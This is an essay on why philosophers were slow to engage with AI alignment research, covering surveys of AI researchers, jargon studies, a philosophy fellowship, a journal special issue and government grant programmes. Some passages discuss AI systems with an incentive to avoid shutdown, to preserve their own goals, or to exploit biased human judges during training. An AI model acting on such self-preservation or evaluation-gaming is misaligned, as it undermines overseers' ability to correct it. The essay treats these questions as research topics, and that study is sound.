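People who expect advanced AI soon have a further reason to skip journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing. These comments support the explanation based on venue, but they imply that researchers chose their venues because of what they believed about AI. Philosophy journals are often slower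 than these conferences, so the same people had even less reason to write for them.

These exchanges were mostly about machine learning, and following Krueger's advice would not necessarily have reached philosophers. A decision theorist is about as unlikely to read machine learning conference proceedings as LessWrong. However, Krueger said in the comments that his point was not specific to machine learning, and that other academic communities would usually be worth engaging wherever the work could fit.

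### Suspicion of the community

Some academics knew about alignment but kept away because of the people who promoted it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told the publication Transformer that academics were suspicious of these people, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing academics in general, and her own field is computer science. Defining the problems better would do little to remove this distrust, and keen recruiters might make it worse.

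In a post on the forum, Krueger blamed part of the problem on ideas that LessWrong had endorsed without enough support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents" or may base their decisions on what other, imagined AIs might do. These ideas, he wrote, led some established researchers to place the site's users on the peak of "mount stupid", where a beginner knows very little but feels most confident.

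Both ideas are close to decision theory, and Dai even listed reasoning about distant superintelligences among the topics philosophers could help with. The topics that gave philosophers the best reason to take part may therefore have damaged the field's reputation with computer scientists. This complicates the explanation based on fringe reputation, because ideas that sound absurd to computer scientists may be ordinary thought experiments to philosophers.

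### Whether recruits would make progress

Yudkowsky and others doubt that the field could make progress just by recruiting talented outsiders, because they think good alignment work is hard to recognise. A brilliant newcomer and the people who hired her may both be unable to tell whether she is working on the real difficulty. If this view is right, the absence of philosophers would be a smaller loss than Dai supposed.

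Thornley gave the premise some support when he observed that checking philosophical work isn't much quicker than producing it. ARC's contest is also compatible with it, since few entries were new to ARC. However, entrants had only a short time and no training from ARC, so the contest is weak evidence of what a philosopher could do in several years.

If good work is hard to recognise, exact statements become more valuable, because a mathematician can check a proof about a shutdown button without help, even if it takes an expert to judge whether the theorem matters. The critic's defence of journals also applies here, since outsiders can at least recognise work that repeats something in their own literature. But if only insiders can judge the rest, Yudkowsky's claim is difficult to test, because they can cite an outsider's failure as evidence for it and just as easily dismiss her apparent success.

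Difficulty in judging quality also affects who gets into the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been selecting people for a new team, told Transformer that an applicant he didn't know was "literally a random person from the internet" whom he would have to vet, and that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. A philosopher with no friends in the field would have been among the applicants who needed vetting.

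## Surveys, reading trials and studies of specialist vocabulary

Surveys can reach researchers who never visit the alignment forums, and reading trials can record how they react to a particular text. Vael Gates, Collin Burns and Severin Field ran the most relevant studies, but they recruited AI and machine learning researchers rather than philosophers or decision theorists. Their results can still show whether academics needed the alignment community's vocabulary to follow its arguments, and what they wanted before they would work on its problems.

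### What AI researchers had heard of

Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and five on informal recommendation. Most worked at universities, and 38 were doctoral students. In the interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

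In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about more specific terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the final sample of 111 were academics. Participants rated their knowledge of each term on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

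| Term | Meaning | At most heard of it, whole sample | At most heard of it, academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems do what people intend | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as power | 63% | 70% |
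| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others | 41% | 44% |

The last two terms come from machine learning, so specialisation explains some of this ignorance. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it.

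Two-thirds of Field's sample knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The two samples are too different to establish a trend, but the figures are consistent with the rise in public attention after ChatGPT. The community's more specialised terms were less widely known than the name of the field.

People who didn't know a term often accepted the idea behind it. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. In the same sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

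Field nevertheless suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only 15% of the participants who knew scalable oversight fairly well agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.30 with the same belief, and at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

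These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about the off switch. Familiarity was almost unrelated to whether participants thought technical researchers should be concerned, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms better and worried more, which may explain part of the pattern. Even if the relationship is real, people may have read the literature because they were already worried.

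### Explaining the problem in conversation

Gates also tested whether researchers would accept the arguments when explained in ordinary language. In the interviews, Gates described an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, instructions that are hard to turn into mathematics. Gates then asked what each researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

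Of the 95 people who gave some response, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Thirty of the people who accepted it had never heard of AI alignment, and those who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept it. People therefore didn't need the community's vocabulary to understand or assess its central claim, at least with an interviewer there to explain. Researchers in mathematics or theory, whose methods are perhaps the closest to a decision theorist's, were among those less likely to accept the argument, though each subfield had few people.

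Gates presented them with a second argument, that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. This is the worry behind the shutdown problem, stated without utility functions. They were again divided. The most common objections were that designers would not give a system an objective with this effect, and that humans or other AI systems would be monitoring it.

These criticisms are relevant, and nobody needed a formal model to make them. But a formal model would have helped to answer them, because Soares and colleagues had proved in 2015 that their own attempt at a safe objective failed. An interviewee who knew only the informal argument could reasonably assume that such an objective was easy to write.

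Far fewer people wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 who answered the question, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Of the others, some had different priorities or skills, some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and some felt too far from the forefront of this research to be a good fit. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so true interest was probably lower than 13 in 55.

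Maheen Shermohammed, who analysed the interviews with Gates's help, concluded that interested researchers were looking for concrete technical problems that suited their existing skills. This is some of the best survey evidence that poorly specified problems kept people from contributing. But a research question can be specific without including a formal definition. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun had a specific question before anyone had formally defined goal misgeneralization.

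Five or six months later, 51% of the participants told Gates's team that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates had no comparison group of people who had not been interviewed, and participants may have wanted to please someone they had enjoyed talking to. One person did most of the transcript coding, and nobody checked it systematically. Even taken at face value, the results show that changing someone's beliefs about alignment is much easier than changing what they work on. Toby Ord had said something similar about philosophers.

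### Which texts researchers preferred

Gates and Burns also ran a small reading trial, in which about 28 researchers who had published at machine learning conferences rated eight short texts and talks. Four were by the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The others were by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, his co-author Ajeya Cotra, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Gates. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

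| Text or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, on how AI changes as systems grow | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gates, on what AI researchers think about AI | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | 3rd |
| Schulman, on common arguments about alignment | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Russell, on myths about AI risk | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
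| Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | Joint 6th | Joint 6th | Joint 4th |
| Christiano, on current alignment research | Joint 6th | No ranking given | Joint 4th |
| Carlsmith, on AI systems that seek power | 8th | Joint 6th | 8th |

Gates and Burns concluded that these readers preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers to more philosophical material. In comments, the readers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on fears or existential risk. The texts by Cotra, Christiano and Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, who may therefore have been recommending the wrong introductions.

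However, the texts differed in author, style and argument at once. LessWrong readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so participants may have preferred a less controversial conclusion. Others may have rated a text highly because they respected its author. One reader proposed swapping the authors' names to test this. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but doubted they would have the money, time and access to researchers to run the test.

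Gates was not an AI researcher and still came second, so a technical career was not essential. But participants knew that Gates was running the survey. They also all read the texts in the same order, so earlier texts may have affected how they judged later ones. The ratings don't record whether anyone changed their mind about alignment.

Carlsmith's low rating matters most for philosophers, because his talk presented the argument he had elsewhere divided into premises with probabilities. Explicit premises evidently did not make up for whatever these readers disliked. Philosophers might well have reversed the ranking, since they are used to thought experiments and arguments about things nobody has observed. An introduction written for a machine learning audience could even put philosophers off if it obscures the conceptual questions they would be best at answering.

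Field's survey included a better-controlled trial. Field measured participants' beliefs before and after they read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell's essay on myths, a warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Beliefs shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any passage had an effect. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but their beliefs ended up about the same whichever passage they read. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a text changes readers' beliefs because they find it convincing.

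### Where the research appeared

Publication outside journals may be a separate barrier, and Kirchner and colleagues measured part of it in *Researching Alignment Research*, using 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints on alignment. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly as preprints. In another survey from 2022, by Thibodeau and colleagues, about half of the respondents considered the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research.

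The split between theory and application matters more here than the totals. A philosopher who looked only at preprints would have found mainly applied work. The theoretical work, which was closer to her subject, was on a forum she had no professional reason to visit. This gives some support to the venue explanation, although the forum's theoretical posts may also have been less exact or harder to read.

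The totals are hard to interpret because a post can be much shorter than a paper, and because the collection missed some recent preprints. Kirchner and colleagues also counted what researchers published, not who read it, so the totals don't show whether philosophers read the preprints or discussed the forum posts with colleagues.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. They found that few people connected AI safety with AI ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected of the 4,564 authors in their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

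Both groups in this division publish at academic conferences, so moving alignment work from forums to conferences would not necessarily have brought it to other disciplines. But Roytburg and Miller classified papers by vocabulary, using 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. An ethicist who wrote about a safety problem entirely in her own discipline's words would have counted as working on ethics. Their method could therefore miss the kind of translation that might draw philosophers to alignment.

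### Jargon and citations

Research on other sciences gives a better idea of how specialist vocabulary affects a paper's readership. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) found that, among 21,486 articles about caves, those with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations. None of the articles with more than 450 citations had any jargon in the title, according to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021). Cave research, like alignment, brings together people from several disciplines, each with its own terms.

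Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, looked for the same effect across 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They gave each word a score for how closely it belongs to a subfield:

score = log(P(word | subfield) / P(word)) / −log P(word and subfield together).

The top of the fraction compares how common the word is in the subfield with how common it is overall. The bottom keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words in a subfield and one in 10,000 overall, and the subfield contributes 1% of all the text. The top is log 10 and the bottom is log 100,000, so the score is 0.2. In epistemology, the study of knowledge, the most distinctive word was "epistemic", with a score of 0.356.

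Lucy and colleagues also scored the separate meanings of common words. "Bias", for example, refers to a voltage in electronics, a preference in psychology and an error in climate science. A list of rare words would miss this kind of jargon, and alignment has plenty of it. A moral philosopher who reads "consequentialism" in a forum post may misunderstand it without realising.

Jargon was associated with more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but nearly always with less influence on other disciplines. Steven Byrnes had defended jargon as useful among insiders, but this result suggests that it may also limit their influence outside their field. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, a 2023 paper on software that picks out the terms a particular reader won't know, cites a survey of health scientists in which researchers working across disciplines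 reported that mismatched terms made communication harder.

Plain writing is not always associated with more citations, however. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice about abstracts in several disciplines and found that half of the recommendations, including the usual advice to be brief and clear, were associated with fewer citations when followed. All of these results are correlations. A paper on a narrow subject tends to contain more specialist terms and interest fewer people, so removing the terms might not bring it more readers.

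### Philosophers and their own jargon

*Jargon for Trouble* (Noichl, 2021) analysed 64,813 philosophy articles published since 2000. Noichl had no usable list of philosophical jargon, so he measured how common each word is in ordinary English. On his scale, "muffin", which appears about ten times in a million words, scores 4, and "basically", which appears about a hundred times, scores 5. A title such as "Fragmentalist Presentist Perdurantism" gets a very low average because its words are so rare.

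Noichl found that articles with plainer titles received more citations, after adjusting for the articles' age. The difference was 0.92 citations after ten years, when the average article in his sample had 6.45. He found a similar pattern for abstracts. He called the analysis a weekend project, asked others to check it, and said he could not tell whether difficult titles put readers off or were just more common on specialised articles.

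Noichl found that article titles in twenty highly regarded journals used slightly rarer words than titles in the other journals. Noichl made the comparison after a reader suggested that weak papers might use jargon to look sophisticated. So philosophers do not seem to regard technical language as a sign of poor work. They learn new terms throughout their careers, and a philosopher who can follow a debate about perdurantism (a theory of how objects persist through time) could presumably learn what a mesa-optimizer is.

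A philosopher who could learn the alignment community's terms might still not have bothered. She learns her own discipline's terms because her colleagues, referees and students use them, but she had no such reason to learn the alignment community's terms until journals began to publish on its problems. The same number of unfamiliar words may therefore have been a greater obstacle in a forum post than in a philosophy article, and citation counts within philosophy can't measure the difference.

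Noichl's measure also misses technical uses of ordinary words, as one of his readers objected. Philosophers use "free", "physical" and "valid" in special senses and sometimes wrongly think they understand each other, whereas readers who meet a rare word at least know to look for a definition. By his method, "sharp left turn" would count as plain English and "corrigibility" as jargon. Yet philosophers published on corrigibility, which had an exact model, while even specialists disagreed about what the sharp left turn was.

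Noichl was following up Justin Weinberg's *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Weinberg had listed the 50 most cited articles on mind or consciousness in philosophy journals between 1980 and 2010. Chalmers's paper on the singularity was in the top twenty, with 168 citations, even though it was one of the newest on the list and had the community's own term in its title. The count includes citations from every discipline, so it doesn't show how many philosophers read the paper. One commenter doubted that wording matters much at the top of such a list, because people follow well-known authors whatever they call their papers.

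## Attempts to bring outsiders in

Some organisations have tried to remove these obstacles. A nonprofit paid philosophers to spend seven months on AI safety, and a leading philosophy journal then published an issue on the subject. A British government institute rewrote alignment problems for separate disciplines and offered grants. A group of alignment researchers is founding a journal. Nobody designed these programmes as experiments. Each changed several things at once, though they did not all change the same things.

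### Paying philosophers to learn the field

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) describes a Center for AI Safety programme that offered philosophers a $60,000 grant, plus student fees and help with housing, to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. The center mainly wanted doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, but some of the eventual fellows were professors.

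The organisers brought philosophers in without first trying to define the problems. On its *About Us* page, the Center for AI Safety called the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and argued that philosophers were particularly well suited to clarify them. The fellowship is therefore a fairly good test of the other explanations, because it removed several barriers while the definitions were still missing.

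The grant made it easier for a young philosopher to set aside her own research for a while, and seven months of full-time work gave her time to learn the vocabulary. Guest speakers included well-known philosophers such as Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul. They also included Rohin Shah, Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, who between them had co-written the main papers on goal misgeneralization and the DeepMind restatement of the sharp left turn. Fellows could ask them what these terms meant.

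The time commitment was still an obstacle for some. One doctoral student, commenting on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, was quite interested but unsure about taking seven months off. The organisers replied that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. In the same thread, Wei Dai suggested his list of problems, with metaphilosophy at the top, and the organisers promised to look at it.

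At the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that a dozen academic philosophers had produced 21 papers and started three workshops at philosophy conferences. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page gives the number of papers as 18, perhaps because the page is older. Elliott Thornley released the fellows' first draft paper on 20 February. By mid-June, other fellows had released drafts on shutdown, rule-based ethics for AI, and instrumental convergence.

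Philosophers had taken about nine years to publish on the shutdown problem, but Simon Goldstein's draft came out on 31 May, five months after the fellowship began. The 2015 paper had not changed, which suggests that time, money and contact with the field mattered more than wording, at least for people willing to apply.

Some of those people were already interested in AI. Rutgers University describes Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, as a philosopher of language and religion who also works on decision theory, and who turned partly to AI and ethics during graduate school. He was probably new to alignment, but he already saw AI as a subject for philosophers.

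The fellows also posted drafts on the Alignment Forum for feedback, which are collected in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. According to a note on a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, "Dan", presumably the Center's director Dan Hendrycks, helped to post it. Only members could post there directly, so the two professors may have needed a member's help.

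### Twenty-two papers and where they started

In June 2023, the fellowship's organisers advertised a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, edited by Kirk-Giannini and Hendrycks. It had received more than 30 papers by the end of the year. The journal's seventh issue of 2025 is almost certainly this special issue. The Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek lists 22 papers in it without naming the special issue, but their subjects fit, and Kirk-Giannini co-wrote one of them.

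If most of the 22 came from those first submissions, authors had a far better chance of acceptance than the 5% or less that Wolfgang Schwarz gave for highly ranked philosophy journals. A special issue therefore gives authors a stronger incentive to submit, as well as a better place to publish.

The table groups the papers by starting point: a formal model or method, an existing argument or thesis, a problem framed on the forums, or a subject that philosophers already studied. The grouping is based on abstracts for eight papers and on titles alone for the other 14, so some may belong in a different group.

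| Starting point | First author | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Formal model or method | Thornley | The shutdown problem |
| Formal model or method | Goldstein | Shutdown-seeking AI |
| Formal model or method | Neth | Off-switching not guaranteed |
| Formal model or method | Levinstein | Still no lie detector for language models |
| Formal model or method | Bales | Will AI avoid exploitation? |
| Stated argument or thesis | Thorstad | Against the singularity hypothesis |
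| Stated argument or thesis | Gallow | Instrumental divergence |
| Stated argument or thesis | Sharadin | Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence |
| Stated argument or thesis | Boudry | The selfish machine? |
| Existing philosophy | Harding | What is AI safety? What do we want it to be? |
| Existing philosophy | D'Alessandro | Deontology and safe artificial intelligence |
| Existing philosophy | Tarsney | Deception and manipulation in generative AI |
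| Existing philosophy | Gabriel | A matter of principle? |
| Existing philosophy | Zhi-Xuan | Beyond preferences in AI alignment |
| Existing philosophy | Rudolph | Bias, machine learning, and conceptual engineering |
| Existing philosophy | Lloyd | Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining |
| Existing philosophy | Tubert | Existentialist risk and value misalignment |
| Existing philosophy | Hong | Group prioritarianism |
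| Existing philosophy | Long | Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare? |
| Existing philosophy | Millière | Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment |
| Unclear from the title | Cappelen | AI safety: a climb to Armageddon? |
| Unclear from the title | Kasirzadeh | Two types of AI existential risk |

Half of the papers start from existing philosophy, five from a formal model or method, and four from a stated argument or thesis. No paper clearly starts from a forum framing, and none of the titles mentions inner alignment, mesa-optimization, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or the sharp left turn. However, a paper can address a forum problem without naming it in the title. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper on lie detectors deals with a version of ELK, but they were responding to an experiment, not to the original ELK report.

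The largest group shows that many philosophers did not need exact definitions. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Christian Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we usually apply to people. William D'Alessandro asks whether an AI would be safe if it followed deontological morality, which judges acts by rules and duties instead of results alone. D'Alessandro tried out this question on the Alignment Forum in *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023), a year before addressing it in the journal in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024).

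In *What is AI safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argued that a project should count as AI safety exactly if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. Many safety researchers instead emphasise catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini preferred the simpler definition partly because it treats bias, misinformation and privacy as continuous with the field's traditional subjects. On their definition, far more academics were already working on AI safety than one would guess from the forums.

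Philosophers also supplied some of the missing precision themselves. Nick Bostrom had stated instrumental convergence in prose, which was enough for Gallow to turn it into a problem he could answer with decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires were selected at random and worked out what the agent would tend to choose. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. The second bias supports part of Bostrom's view.

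In the same journal, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) attacked the thesis without a formal model. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they disputed the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They argued that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An AI that makes paperclips wouldn't break this requirement by deciding to stop wanting paperclips, because once it had dropped the goal, it would have no paperclip goal left to fail at. Its designers might still expect it to resist such a change, but on this view they cannot justify that expectation by appealing to rationality alone.

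At least ten of the issue's 22 first authors had an earlier connection to organisations concerned with AI risk. Seven appear in the fellowship's news, and three others (Levinstein, Tarsney and Thorstad) had reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk for Open Philanthropy. The journal gave the first authors a recognised place to publish, but many of them already knew the problems.

### Questions written for separate disciplines

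The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It wanted researchers who "may have never considered this topic before" (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, advertised a related meeting on a chat site for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs (Irving 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He was looking for complexity theorists and other experts where they already talked, instead of waiting for them to find a forum about alignment.

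In *Our priority research areas*, AISI organised the agenda as "discipline-specific questions" and advised readers to go straight to their own subject. It gave each discipline a task in roughly its own terms:

- Complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, should look for guarantees and proofs of impossibility about methods for supervising AI. The *Computational Complexity Theory* page asks under what conditions these methods have desirable equilibria.
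- Economists should find incentives that lead strategic AI systems to good outcomes, as *Economic Theory and Game Theory* explains, and check whether proposals still work under different assumptions about equilibrium.
- Learning theorists should study how training affects behaviour in new situations. In *Learning Theory*, AISI lists a "hidden optimiser" among the possible causes of failure, which is close to the worry about mesa-optimizers.

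The question for cognitive scientists shows how much this kind of translation changes a problem. Developers often train a model on people's judgements of its work. In *Cognitive Science*, AISI points out that these judgements may contain systematic errors because people have limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. It asks how to design an evaluation that reduces these errors.

If five judges are each wrong about 20% of the answers and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if they share a bias and are all wrong about the same 20%, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and adding more judges will not help. The model will then learn to produce answers that exploit the bias.

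The human simulator in the ELK report raises this difficulty because it does well in training by copying people's mistakes. A psychologist can recognise AISI's version as a question about bias and start work without learning about vaults, predictors or reporters. But the translation did little to make the question more precise. AISI did not specify what would count as a solution, so the question is still informal by the standard used for the other problems.

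AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of applications. Under the guidance, shortlisted applicants were to have four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, so they could get help with an unfamiliar subject before the final decision.

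AISI's announcement does not give the number of applicants who were new to alignment, the figure that would best show whether the translation worked. The number of institutions suggests interest well beyond a few specialist groups, but some applicants had clearly worked on the subject before. One of the funded projects comes from LawZero, the nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, and Bengio was also one of the project's advisers.

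The announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the funded fields and adds "and more". It does not mention philosophy, but there may still be a philosopher among the 60. UK AISI also lists seven expert advisers, mostly computer scientists, and describes none of them as a philosopher.

Attempts to attract decision theorists did better, if the term includes economists who study rational choice. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to alignment. Part of their project concerns "memory design", since a developer can make an AI remember or forget things in ways that are impossible with a person. Hubinger and colleagues had come close to this subject when they discussed the absent-minded driver problem, but that discussion was deep inside a paper on mesa-optimization,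 whereas the Alignment Project had a section for economists.

According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy will use his grant to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. If he succeeds, the model may supply some of the precision that inner alignment lacked. He is an engineering professor and also leads a team at Google DeepMind, so he was already close to the field.

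AISI expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but has since announced in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Newcomers who need time to learn the subject may therefore not have another chance to apply to this fund.

### A journal between the forums and the conferences

In 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal announced plans to publish work that falls between blog posts and machine learning conference papers. They argued that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Forum discussion is fast, they said, but experts seldom examine any but the most popular posts in depth, and universities do not reward them for doing so.

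The founders want to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,200. The founders recognised that other academics might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

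One reviewer could earn a further $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, which the journal would publish with the paper. The reviewer would explain who should read the paper, what it contributes, how it relates to earlier work and what its weaknesses are. A philosopher could then judge whether an unfamiliar paper was worth reading without relying on the author's account or knowing forum members' opinions. The founders tried the idea at a conference in 2025 and found very little conflict between reviewers and authors.

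The organisers found it harder to decide whether to include philosophy. After the first announcement, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and asked whether the journal would accept very abstract and speculative work. An organiser replied that the journal could review work in a field only if it had a good editor in that field. He also worried about publishing work with less objective criteria in a new technical journal, because "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". He suggested that someone could help by compiling a list of good examples, and the reader first suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory.

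By early September 2026, the Alignment Journal listed decision theory and "moral philosophy, including metaethics" among the subjects it especially welcomed. It asks for claims that would still matter without any particular AI model or benchmark, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Philosophical work can meet this standard without mathematics. Survival stories built on two premises might meet it, but a post that only summarises its author's fears would not. The journal also invites failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain why they failed.

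Several people who posed the older problems are helping to run the journal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, is a senior editor, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, is an adviser. Their involvement should help authors whose work depends on those problems, but an outsider may wonder how its editors will treat someone who thinks the problems are misconceived.

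Another reader complained that the first announcement sounded as if the founders had written it for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The reader thought general academics might conclude that the post was not meant for them. One of the founders replied that this was "just how we tend to talk" and promised to use more conventional language. The exchange is a small piece of evidence for the vocabulary explanation, because the founders were trying to reach academics but used the community's language without noticing.

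It is too early to tell whether any of this works. In September, the journal announced that it was just beginning to invite selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone sometime in October. It did not announce any published papers.

### Money, prestige and public concern

All of these programmes offered money or prestige along with a clearer way into the field. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records a grant of $1,433,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the philosophy fellowship in February 2023. Part of the grant paid for a workshop and competition prizes, but it still provided up to $119,000 for each of the dozen fellows. Some philosophers might have worked on alignment years earlier if they had been offered a similar sum, even if nothing else had changed.

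The Alignment Project, AISI's fund, was larger still. Transformer estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. The Alignment Project exceeded that from the start and eventually grew to £27 million. Economists who applied may have been attracted by the money as well as by the wording of the questions.

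Public concern about AI rose at the same time. The Center for AI Safety announced its fellowship almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public reaction to ChatGPT cannot explain why the organisers started the fellowship. But they asked for journal papers in June 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and soon after the Center published its widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center was therefore recruiting philosophers while also raising the public standing of the subject.

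Philosophers' interest also continued outside these programmes. *Philosophical Studies* later invited papers for an issue on superintelligent robots, according to Philosophy of Computing's *July Edition*. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* introduced another new journal, whose first issue opened with the exchange on AI survival stories. Some of the 22 papers might have appeared even without a fellowship or a special issue.

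The speed of the fellows' work is harder to explain by public concern alone, because they wrote on particular alignment problems rather than just on AI in general. But we still can't tell from it whether the money, the lectures or the free time made the difference. A fairer test would have compared the fellows with philosophers who applied and narrowly missed a place, but the Center did not report what those applicants went on to do.

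### Tractable questions and the hardest ones

A programme designed to help newcomers succeed will favour questions they can make progress on, which may not be the most important ones. AISI's criteria for assessing proposals included feasibility and "actionability". If Dai is right about legible problems, answering the easier questions may also be dangerous because it may hasten deployment.

UK AISI's agenda offers a partial answer in its page for complexity theorists, which suggests that formalising some intuitive concepts could make intractable problems "suddenly approachable", as entropy did for information theory. On this view, work on a tractable question can lead to progress on a hard one. In introducing the Alignment Project, the organisers wrote that they had deliberately chosen areas they thought the safety community underrated. They accepted proposals outside their list, and AISI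 admitted that the list gave more detail on subjects its own teams had studied, such as debate between AI systems.

The journal's organiser was blunter about philosophy, writing that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded "the sort of work that actually matters". But he also wanted to know whether reviewers could meaningfully improve such work and whether publication would credibly signal its quality. Work on the hardest questions may not meet those conditions, because nobody yet agrees on what a good answer looks like.

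How much effort these programmes divert depends on what their recruits would otherwise have done. An economist who takes up a question about incentives would probably have worked on something else in economics, so this takes no effort away from the hardest alignment problems. The objection is more serious for people already in the field, who may change their topics to suit a grant or a journal. Even then, the loss may be small if, like Thornley, they did not expect to make progress on the largest questions.
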